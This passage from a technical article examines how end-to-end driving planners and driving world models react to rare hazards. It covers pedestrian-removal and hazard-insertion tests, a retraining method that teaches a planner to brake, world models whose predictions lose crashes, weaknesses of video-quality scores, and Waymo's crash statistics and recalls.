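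Objects inserted into an image may look artificial, unlike pedestrians who were there when it was taken. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead removed pedestrians from real images and filled the gaps with plausible background. A detector reported a pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. The researchers also made a third version of each scene, which kept the pedestrian but was darkened and tinted to resemble night.

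They measured how far apart two plans, X and Y, are by averaging the distance between them over 2.5 seconds:

D(X, Y) = average of ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

- F = D(plan with the pedestrian, plan without her)
- I = D(plan in the original light, plan in the night-style light)

In scenes where the pedestrian required no reaction, removing her should leave the plan alone. Yang and colleagues turned this into a specificity score:

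specificity score = exp(−F / 0.5 m)

A shift of 10 centimetres scores 0.82 and a shift of half a metre scores 0.37. This score differs slightly from specificity as a share of scenes because it gives partial credit for small shifts. The six tested planners scored between 0.44 and 0.84.

Yang and colleagues point out that a planner blind to pedestrians would score a perfect 1, because its plan is the same with and without a pedestrian, making F zero. They therefore interpret the score alongside a measure of hazard sensitivity, which compares the safety of the two plans in scenes that call for a reaction. This measure runs from −1 to 1, and the blind planner would score 0. The six planners scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the paths that human drivers had taken scored 0.57.

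They then counted how often a planner really avoided a pedestrian. In 246 scenes from Singapore, they looked for cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of her. They also ran each scene with a reported speed of 4 or 8 m/s, because most of the recorded cars were standing still. This gave 787 cases across the six planners. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre on average and increased the average clearance by at least as much. Only 15 cases (1.9%) qualified.

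The threshold for movement was low, since braking at 0.5 m/s² for 2.5 seconds would meet it. The threshold for clearance is more questionable, because the study's formula can count a correct stop as a loss of clearance. If a car travelling at 8 m/s drives through a pedestrian standing 10 metres ahead and continues on the other side, its average clearance is 3.6 metres. If it instead brakes evenly and stops three metres short of her, the average is 3.2 metres, because it stays near her. The 1.9% figure may therefore be too low.

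Other results from the same study suggest that the correction would be small. For every planner, the median change in planned distance was at most eight centimetres, so the plans hardly braked. At 8 m/s, SimLingo's plans hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases when she was visible and 36.6% when she had been removed. DiffusionDrive's figures were 7.6% and 9.2%. DiffusionDrive hit fewer people mainly because it planned to cover only half the distance that human drivers covered. The false speeds may have confused the planners that receive several frames, because the street doesn't move between those frames. But with only the recorded speeds, one of 53 cases was genuine avoidance, which is the same rate.

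The change in lighting moved every planner's path further on average than removing the pedestrian did, with F between 23% and 47% of I. Changing the plan at night isn't always a mistake, and Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made their simulated expert drive more slowly in the dark. But three of the six planners planned to drive faster, DiffusionDrive by 37%, and passed closer to the pedestrian as a result. These planners react too little to people and too much to the light, so making them less responsive overall would worsen their reaction to people, which is the more dangerous fault.

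### More hazards, and a car that can replan

To test hazards less familiar than pedestrians and parked cars, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, gave an image editor written instructions to add 21 kinds of hazard to nuScenes scenes, including collapsed road surfaces and conflicts at junctions. They kept 3,181 edited scenes. People checked 168 of these by hand and judged 163 acceptable. In each scene, the researchers marked the area the car had to avoid and counted a plan as unsafe if the car's body would enter it.

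All seven planners did badly, with unsafe rates from 78% for ST-P3 to 92% for DrivoR. Impromptu VLA changed its path most when the hazard appeared but was not the safest, so a large reaction can still be the wrong one. The unsafe rate covers only plans made with the hazard in view. Without the matching rate for the unedited images, we can't tell how much seeing the hazard made the plans safer.

All the tests so far are open-loop, but a car on the road makes a new plan many times before it reaches an obstacle. A planner that brakes too gently when it is 20 metres away might brake harder at 15 metres, so an open-loop test can make it look worse than it is.

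Fail2Drive, which Simon Gerstenecker, Andreas Geiger and Katrin Renz introduced in 2026, is a closed-loop test, meaning that the planner drives the simulated car. Planners consistently did worse on its paired CARLA routes when the route included something new, and several ignored new obstacles because they had only memorised how to avoid familiar ones. A closed-loop test that uses only familiar obstacles would therefore overstate a planner's sensitivity to hazards.

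Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 in closed loop with scenes reconstructed from real recordings. In 38 scenes, they had the car ahead either drive on as recorded or stop at a point on its recorded path. In 24 of these scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car. The ego vehicle never hit the other car when that car drove on. When the other car stopped, the ego vehicle slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the control run, but still hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes.

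They also placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, although braking at 1.4 m/s² or less would have been enough at the points where the planner failed to stop. The collisions without the obstacle suggest that the reconstructed scenes were already difficult, so the increase is more informative than the total. Replanning did not correct the weak reaction, at least for this planner.

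### Why the information has so little effect

A failure to brake has three possible explanations. The hazard may be missing from the planner's latent representation, the planner may be unable to produce a path that stops, or the hazard may be represented but influence the path too little. Each needs a different fix, and Cercola and colleagues tried to determine which explanation applied in CARLA.

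One test compared 144 scenes that had an obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead with empty versions of the same sites. Alpamayo 1.5 planned a path into the obstacle in 58.1% of its attempts. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's latents. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it ranked them correctly 99.8% of the time. The latents therefore contained information about the hazard, although the classifier's success doesn't prove that the planner uses it.

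The planned forward movement depended mostly on how the car had been moving. On real recordings, removing the record of past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. This fits the copycat problem, in which a planner learns to continue what it was already doing.

Cercola and colleagues also report that in 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the ego vehicle's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). This is weaker evidence of a planning fault than it sounds, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required the ego vehicle to brake. A good planner would also have paid little attention to their distance.

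To find out whether the planner could produce a safe stop at all, the researchers intervened while it was generating the path. Alpamayo 1.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a path in a series of steps. They added a term to each step:

next version = current version + planner's own step − η × gradient of the penalty

The main part of the penalty grows as the path extends farther past a safe stopping point, so subtracting its gradient pulls the path back. The number η sets the strength of the pull. The planner's weights do not change.

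When the researchers gave the planner the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was only eight metres away, which sometimes left no room to stop. In the closed-loop scenes with the stopped car, collisions fell from 13 out of 24 to none. Since the planner could brake, the best explanation for its failures is that recognising the hazard had too little influence on its plans.

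This is more a diagnosis than a repair, because a car on the road doesn't receive the exact position of every obstacle. The researchers therefore tried to read the position from the model's latents. On CARLA sites held out of training, this reduced unsafe plans from 65.0% to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% achieved with exact positions. The improvement did not carry over to the reconstructed scenes. Even after retraining on those scenes, the trigger was better at distinguishing vehicles from an empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A car with that trigger could miss fewer hazards but brake unnecessarily for ordinary traffic ahead.

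### Teaching a planner to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues changed the planner itself, using ReCogDrive after its imitation stage. They found that reinforcement learning on the edited scenes would have had few safe paths to reinforce. The planner's reinforcement learning method compares a group of candidate paths for the same scene and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every candidate runs into the pedestrian and receives the same reward, the planner learns nothing. In 300 hazardous scenes with 32 candidates each, only 1.3% of the groups contained a safe path that training would have reinforced.

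They therefore wrote the correct answers themselves. Each target path follows the recorded route but slows down evenly to stop a metre before the object:

- a = v² / (2Δs), up to a maximum of 8 m/s²
- s(t) = vt − ½at² until the car stops

Here Δs is the distance to the stopping point and s(t) is how far the car has travelled after t seconds. At 30 km/h with an object 12.5 metres ahead, Δs is 11.5 metres and the deceleration is 3.0 m/s². If even braking at 8 m/s² can't prevent the collision, the planner still learns from the target to slow down as much as possible.

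The training set had 11,742 examples of this kind. On their own, they could have taught the planner to brake for the slight visual traces of editing instead of for a blocked road, because every picture with a computer-generated object would have called for braking. This would have been another case of causal confusion. The researchers therefore added 11,742 examples with the same kinds of object shifted harmlessly four metres to the side of the car's path, and used the recorded human driving as the correct answer. The traces of editing then appeared equally often with and without braking, so they no longer predicted it. Each pass through the data also included 11,742 unedited scenes, to preserve ordinary driving.

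Training changed only the component that produces the path and took 276 steps. The table shows the results on new scenes, averaged over all four distances.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, inserted pedestrians and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Safety gain, inserted animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Standard NAVSIM score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

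The training set contained no animals, so the results for camels, cows, horses, sheep and deer in the second row are good evidence that the planner had learned more than a list of objects. The third row uses unedited images with a false speed, so traces of editing cannot explain those results. Retraining hardly affected ordinary driving. In the original versions of the test scenes, the retrained planner shortened its path by a fifth or more in only 0.9% of cases. Because the part of the network that interprets the images did not change during retraining, it must already have contained the information needed for braking, as Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo 1.5.

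The retrained planner is still far from safe. More than half of its plans for scenes with inserted pedestrians and cars failed, although full braking could have prevented the collision in about 94% of all test cases. The researchers did not tune the training recipe, so a better one may exist. Their test was open-loop and left out hazards that require something other than braking or a quick swerve.

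Theodoridis and colleagues argue that an endless variety of hazards requires only a few reactions, so developers can teach the reactions directly and rely on the pretrained model to recognise when to use them. The results support this for an object that already blocks the road, but provide less evidence for a person who is about to step into it. Many of the harmless training examples show a pedestrian standing four metres to the side and facing the car, and the correct answer is to drive on as the human driver did. That is sensible for most adults on a pavement, but a running child could reach the car's path from there in about a second.

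## Whether driving world models predict collisions

Developers can also use a world model to check a planner's paths before the car follows them, so that the system can reject any path that leads to a predicted collision. This works only if the model predicts the collisions a path would actually cause.

The same kind of model can simulate driving to test a planner. It generates what the car's sensors would record, the planner responds, and the model generates the next sensor data based on that response. If a pedestrian vanishes from the simulation, a planner that would have hit her passes the test. When a car uses the model to compare braking with driving on, the same error makes driving on look like the better choice.

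### Who decides how the traffic moves

Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, to produce camera images and lidar data. They can steer the simulated car, place other road users, change the weather, or describe a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck blocking the road. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision, to test whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how often these replays predict the outcome correctly.

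James (2025) reported in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the British company Wayve designed GAIA-3 to evaluate end-to-end driving systems, because real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce. According to *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the newer GAIA-4 starts from recorded scenes and can let some road users react to the ego vehicle while everything else follows the recording.

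Nvidia's OmniDreams normally takes the road layout and the future positions of surrounding vehicles as input and generates video from them. Used this way, it doesn't predict collisions, because the supplied positions already determine whether one will happen. If the positions come from a recording, the other vehicles can't react when the ego vehicle does something it didn't do in the recording.

BirdDreams, from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, predicts the other vehicles' movements itself. From one camera image, it generates a realistic video and a simple top-down video of the same scene, and each influences the other. The top-down view separates vehicles that overlap in the camera view, and each of its pixels represents the same distance. In one example, a car slows down after the ego vehicle cuts in front of it. When Seo and colleagues trained OmniDreams without the other vehicles'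 paths as input, vehicles sometimes disappeared or made implausible manoeuvres at complex junctions. People judged the traffic in BirdDreams more realistic.

A world model can also produce crashes that real drivers would have avoided. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested TrafficBots V1.5, which generates road users' paths instead of video, on 4,393 recorded scenarios. They ran each scenario once with the model controlling every road user and once with the ego vehicle following its recorded path. In one scenario, the recorded ego vehicle stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind drove into it. Fixing the ego vehicle's path made the traffic clearly less realistic in about 25% of the scenarios. A planner trained in such a simulator could learn that stopping at junctions is dangerous. Schofield and colleagues propose moving some vehicles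 along their recorded paths during training, so that the model learns to deal with traffic it doesn't control.

### What video-quality scores miss

Researchers often judge generated driving videos by their Fréchet Video Distance. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sets out the calculation. A network trained to recognise actions turns each video into a list of 400 numbers, and the score compares the lists for real and generated videos:

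distance = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Here μ is the average list of numbers, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how the numbers vary together. r and g stand for real and generated videos, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better.

The formula compares two collections of videos and doesn't measure whether a particular generated video has the right ending. Suppose 50 of 100 real clips end in a crash, and a model generates a crash for each of the 50 safe clips and a safe ending for each of the 50 crashes. The generated collection could still have the same average and covariance as the real one, in which case the model would get a perfect score despite getting every ending wrong.

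Small objects also have little effect on the score. A pedestrian 30 metres away might be 23 pixels high and 7 wide in a frame of 512 by 320 pixels. Before calculating the score, the software shrinks the frame to a height of 224 pixels and crops it to a square. The pedestrian then fills about 80 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.16%. The crop also removes more than a third of the width, so it may cut out a person at the kerb close to the car.

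Rare errors also barely affect the score. If a model gets one clip in 100 wrong, and the error moves that clip's list by a distance δ, the average list moves by δ/100. If the other clips match, the first term of the formula then rises by at most δ²/10,000. A newer score, JEDi, uses latents from V-JEPA instead, so it can't detect the loss of anything V-JEPA drops.

In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had ten people rate videos from six research models on several qualities, including behavioural safety. A score of 1 meant that a video showed impossible or catastrophic events, and only real recordings could score 10.

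| World model | Fréchet Video Distance | Behavioural safety (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 222 | 2.3 |
| DreamForge | 190 | 2.3 |
| X-Scene | 180 | 2.3 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127 | 2.5 |
| OpenDWM | 90 | 2.6 |
| DiST-4D | 58 | 2.6 |

The models with better video scores did slightly better on safety, but all six did badly. The raters marked videos down for vehicles that teleported, ignored red lights or nearly collided, and for distortions that made traffic signals unreadable.

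These ratings measure how safe the traffic looks, not whether the model predicts collisions. A model that correctly predicted a crash would get a low rating for behavioural safety, while one that turned the same crash into smooth traffic could get a high one.

Liang and colleagues also let an existing planner drive in worlds generated by five models. The planner scored 71 to 79 out of 100 in the open-loop test, but in closed loop it completed only 7% to 14% of its routes on average before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. The test had only five driving sequences and no comparison with the same planner on real images, so the planner may have caused some of the failures.

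### Crashes that disappear from the prediction

The Wisconsin researchers tested collision prediction directly. They chose 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. In every scene, the recording car was involved in the crash. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. The model received one image and the car's actual path, but no information about how anyone else would move. Human assessors decided whether each video contained a collision, without knowing which model had made it.

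Collision recall is the share of actual collisions that a model predicts. When the prediction started half a second before impact, recall was 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM, two published driving world models. The researchers' own model, the neutral world model, reached 86% (95% confidence interval 78% to 91%, based on 100 scenes). Vista and GEM had even lower recall when the prediction started earlier.

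Half a second leaves little room for uncertainty about what will happen. At 50 km/h, a stopped lorry is then only seven metres away. Vista and GEM usually generated a future without a crash anyway, in one of four ways:

- The ego vehicle left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. This was the most common way for both models.
- The other vehicle moved at the same speed as the ego vehicle, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze.
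- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user vanished.

The first two together accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In one scene, the car collided with a van crossing in front of it. Vista made the van disappear, while GEM stopped the car. In another, the car rear-ended the vehicle ahead. Vista kept both moving at the same speed, and GEM made the vehicle ahead accelerate away.

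If a world model changes the ego vehicle's path in its prediction, the result is especially misleading when a system is comparing actions. For example, the system may need to know what will happen if the car drives on, but the model predicts what would happen if it stopped. That prediction may be physically realistic, but it is for the wrong action.

The researchers attribute these errors to survivorship bias, which arises when data include only the cases that turned out well. Ordinary driving recordings contain dangerous moments, but drivers nearly always resolve them safely. For example, a car closes quickly on a queue of traffic, then brakes. A model trained on such recordings has few examples of what happens when the driver doesn't brake, so it may alter the ego vehicle's path or the other traffic to make the scene end safely.

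More recordings of the same kind would not correct this, because they would also show dangerous moments that ended safely. The model needs examples in which nobody avoids the collision.

### Accident videos and a weighted loss

The neutral world model learned from 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 uneventful clips from MM-AU, and 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes. Because most driving is straight, the researchers repeated clips with turns five times. After that, 41% of the training examples were crashes.

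They started with Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. Training adds noise to the latents of a real clip, and the model learns to recover the originals. The researchers first adapted the generator to driving videos. They then trained an extra component to follow a given ego path, and gave road users more weight in the loss:

- loss = average of λ × Σ W × (ẑ − z)²
- W = 1 + A

Here z is the original latent, ẑ is the model's estimate, and λ depends on how much noise was added. A is above zero in the areas that road users occupy and close to zero elsewhere, so an error in a pedestrian counts more than an equal error in the sky. The background still counts enough to keep the picture realistic.

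The extra weight is modest under the published formula. The researchers scale A so that its squares add up to 1 over the whole clip in each latent channel. If a pedestrian fills 150 latent positions evenly, the extra weight at each position is 1/√150, or about 8%. A car that fills 2,000 positions gets about 2%. This favours small road users, but seems unlikely to explain most of the jump in recall from around 10% to 86%.

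The accident videos probably improved recall more than the weighted loss did, though the researchers did not measure the two effects separately. They tested the weighted loss only on how closely road users followed prescribed movements, where it helped, especially with pedestrians. In a related test of the complete model, vehicles covered on average 96% of the prescribed sideways displacement, and pedestrians 84%. A pedestrian scripted to end up in front of the car could therefore stop short of its path.

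Learning from crashes also led the model to predict a few that did not happen. On 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, it generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% each for Vista and GEM. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. The MM-AU clips are the fairer test because they look like the accident videos. If the model had only learned that this kind of footage ends in a crash, its false collision rate would have been much higher than 8%.

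Video quality on routine driving was comparable or better. The three models therefore had broadly similar video scores but very different collision recall, as we would expect given the weaknesses of those scores.

There are two reasons to treat the 86% cautiously. First, the test scenes came from a separate part of the same collection as the training accidents. Second, the ego vehicle's path, which the models received as four positions, may have revealed the crash. The frames appear to be a sixth of a second apart, which would put the first position about 0.8 seconds after the prediction starts. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions would come after the crash and might show the sudden stop or sideways jolt it caused. A model trained on accidents could learn to recognise that pattern.

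The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens any clue to the crash, and gave the same paths to Vista and GEM. But a path that a planner proposes contains no trace of a crash that hasn't happened yet, so tests with proposed paths are better evidence that the model can help with driving decisions.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers ran two such tests. In each, the model generated one future for each of two paths. Software scored these futures with a formula like NAVSIM's, but measured safety from the generated video. A detector finds road users in the frames and estimates their distance from the ego vehicle. The safety multiplier is 1 if no road user comes within half a metre. Otherwise, it is at most 0.5, and the sooner one comes that close, the lower it is. A time margin replaces NAVSIM's time to collision and depends on when a road user first comes within a metre. If the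 model predicts that continuing at the present speed would be dangerous, the progress term rewards slowing down instead of moving forward.

The first test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, proposed very different paths. In each scene, one path had a good official score (above 0.9) and the other a bad one (below 0.2). Each planner proposed the good path in half the scenes, so always trusting the same planner would have been right half the time.

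| How the path was chosen | Average official score |
|---|---|
| With Vista's predictions | 0.637 |
| With the neutral world model's predictions | 0.783 |
| Always the better path | 0.959 |

The averages imply that Vista picked the good path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes, and the neutral world model in about 77% to 82%. Neither model had trained on NAVSIM data. However, the scenes were unusual because each included a good path. If both planners had proposed driving into a pedestrian, even perfect predictions could not have produced a safe choice. This is a concern because planners in the insertion tests often failed to propose a safe path.

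For the second test, a person drove a van along a closed route while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a cart. The six trials varied the dummy's clothing, whether there was snow, and whether the dummy emerged from in front of or behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers took five images before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was responding to it. For each image, the models had to choose between continuing and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

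| Model | Continued before the crossing | Braked during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The first column corresponds to specificity and the second to sensitivity. Vista had perfect specificity because it never braked too early, but it would have driven on towards the dummy in 70% of the images taken during the crossing. All three of the neutral world model's errors came from the last image before the dummy moved, and braking slightly early there would have done little harm.

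In one of the crossing images, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 based on the neutral world model's predictions. With Vista's predictions, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, because the dummy in its videos tended to stay the same distance away while the van moved forward. The proposed path for continuing showed no sign of a crash, so this is stronger evidence of useful prediction than the dashcam test.

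The sample is still very small, since ten images from one trial are not independent tests. The van approached at only about 7 to 14 km/h, and the researchers had edited test staff out of some images.

### Why most warnings would be false

Suppose a developer used the neutral world model as an alarm, which sounds whenever the model predicts a collision on the car's present path. Its usefulness would depend on how often collisions really happen:

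share of warnings that are true = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

Here r is the collision recall, f is the false collision rate, and h is the share of time windows that lead to a collision. If one window in 10,000 does, then

0.86 × 0.0001 / (0.86 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.1%

In 10,000 windows, the system would give about 800 false warnings and, on average, 0.86 true ones. Each window lasts about four seconds, so the system would give a warning about every 50 seconds over about 11 hours of driving. Cars normally go much longer than 11 hours between collisions, so the share of warnings that are true would be even lower.

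The 8% false collision rate is uncertain because it comes from only four of 50 clips, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. Even at 1%, the highest rate on nuScenes, only 0.9% of warnings would be true. For half of the warnings to be true, the model would have to give a false warning in only about one of every 11,600 safe windows.

A collision is about 11 times as likely after a warning, but that raises its probability only from 0.01% to 0.1%. With the losses assumed earlier for the concrete block, a car should make a full stop only if the probability exceeds 0.5%. A better response would be to check the scene with another sensor, provided that sensor doesn't make the same mistakes.

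Comparing two paths reduces the effect of false collision predictions, because a false prediction matters only if it changes which path scores higher. Suppose both paths are safe, and the model falsely predicts a collision on each 8% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model predicts a collision on the better path but not on the other in 0.08 × 0.92, or 7.4%, of cases. But the two predictions start from the same image, so they may share errors. If the model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian in both futures, both scores fall and the better path may still score higher.

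Mistakes are often less serious too. If one path takes the car past a parked van at 40 km/h and the other at 35 km/h, wrongly choosing the slower one delays the car by a second or two, which is much less serious than needless emergency braking. Comparing paths also comes closer to identifying a hazard. When the model predicts a collision if the car drives on but not if it slows down, the prediction includes a way to avoid the collision.

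This advantage largely disappears when hard braking is the only alternative to driving on. Any false prediction that driving on will cause a collision can then make the car brake, just as a false alarm would. Developers would need to include milder options, such as slowing gently or moving over, and test how often the model makes the car brake hard on ordinary roads.

### What each level of testing can establish

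In their October 2026 survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide tests of world models into four levels and warn against using a result at one level as proof of safety at another.

| Level | What a good result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Predictions match what happened in the tested scenes | Whether the planner uses them well |
| Planning | Predictions lead to better choices among the tested paths | Whether the car can carry out the choice in time |
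| Behaviour | The car avoids harm when it acts on its choices in the tested conditions | Whether it will do so elsewhere or after an update |
| Operational | Monitoring, intervention and recovery work during repeated use and after updates | Conditions and software versions outside the test |

Collision recall measures only the world model, while the car's choice also depends on the software that scores the predicted futures. A model could predict every crash in the dashcam videos and still not help the car if that software missed the pedestrian in the predictions. A model that misplaced every building could still lead to the right choice. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting errors separately for dangerous moments, and reporting whether the prediction changes correctly when the action changes.

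One proposed planning-level measure is how much worse the chosen path is than the best one available, according to an independent reference. For the 200 disputed NAVSIM scenes, this gap averaged 0.959 − 0.783 = 0.176 with the neutral world model and 0.322 with Vista. It shows how prediction errors affect the decision, which a video-quality score can't do. But NAVSIM replays other road users as recorded, so the reference can also be wrong about how they would have reacted.

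The independence of the reference matters just as much when a world model serves as a simulator. If a planner and its simulator have both learned from recordings in which dangerous moments end safely, the planner may drive on and the simulator may move the hazard out of its way. The planner then passes the test, and the simulation underestimates the crash rate. Wang and colleagues note that simulated tests are useful evidence only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions in which that system will drive.

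The neutral world model has no behaviour-level results yet. In the dummy trials, a human drove the van, and the researchers generated the predictions afterwards from recorded images. The model takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second clip on a single graphics processor. It would have to run about 90 times as fast to compare two paths every half second on that processor. It also uses a single front camera, so it can't predict a collision with a cyclist who is approaching from the side, outside the camera's view.

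## Estimating how often rare hazards are missed

Tests with inserted pedestrians and dashcam crashes show how a system reacts to a hazard. The number of people it will hurt also depends on how often it meets such hazards. The most direct way to estimate that number is to let cars drive and count the crashes.

### What miles without a death can show

Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is F fatal crashes per mile, the probability of seeing none is

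(1 − F)^N ≈ e^(−F × N)

This equals 5% when F × N is ln 20, or about 3. With any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least one fatal crash with a probability of more than 95%. This gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / N

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

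That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers must observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars.

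Fleets have since become much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the best-case distance. But each fatal crash, whoever causes it, raises the upper limit, from 3/N to 4.7/N after the first and to 6.3/N after the second. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the company has also backed away from a claim that its technology was already reducing fatalities.

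Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied self-driving safety, told the magazine that Waymo will need a billion miles. That figure is reasonable because, at human drivers' fatality rate, about 11 people would die over that distance, so a fleet with five or fewer deaths could show that its own rate was lower.

### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

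Injuries are common enough that Waymo's record can already be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its crash tables and the differences it publishes between its record and that estimate.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
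|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles. The human crash rates come from police records and traffic counts, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo would have 74% fewer than expected instead of 82% fewer.

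The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers. Three crashes is a small number, but if crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even its upper end is 85% below the benchmark. The count could rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the severity, and it marks cases without a report as unknown. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed to them.

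An independent study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (2026), used a different method and also found a large advantage for Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's vehicles also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

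The same study has much less evidence about particular hazards. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The estimated rate for cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer than human drivers around cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger dataset has since produced clearer and more favourable results.

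Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

Critics also question what Waymo is being compared with. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Koopman points out that most of the data come from places with fairly good driving conditions. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, rejects a finding by Impact NYC that Waymo had more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile than New York's for-hire drivers. Waymo offers no comparison with professional drivers because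 it knows of no public crash and mileage data that would allow one.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had no occupants. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger. This must account for part of the difference in injuries, but it can't account for most of it, since airbags deploy in empty cars too and an empty car can still injure a pedestrian.

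The pedestrian figures are the best evidence in this record that the cars react to hazards. Waymo argues that its cars drive so much that people regularly step out in front of them from behind parked cars, and that its injury rates would be much higher if its system couldn't handle this. The argument is convincing for hazards the cars encounter often. Individual failures still occur, and Teoh and colleagues mention that the NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

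Waymo's mileage is enough to show that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets they use. It doesn't establish how they compare on deaths, on freeways, in snow or against attentive drivers. It also can't show whether the newest software is safe, because Waymo pools all its releases to get enough data.

### What the cars missed

Waymo's recalls describe particular hazards that its software handled badly. In four recalls from 2025 and 2026, the errors arose at different stages between sensing and braking.

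The first, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles that could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. A chain across an entrance is thin and leaves most of the background visible, so a car may fail to perceive it. The car may also detect the chain but misjudge it as harmless, as happened with the utility pole in Phoenix, and the collision would look the same.

The second concerned school buses. US drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), its cars stopped or slowed for the bus but then drove on too early. They had perceived the bus correctly, but Waymo had also designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The software calculated that the car might be blocking one and prioritized getting out of the way over staying put.

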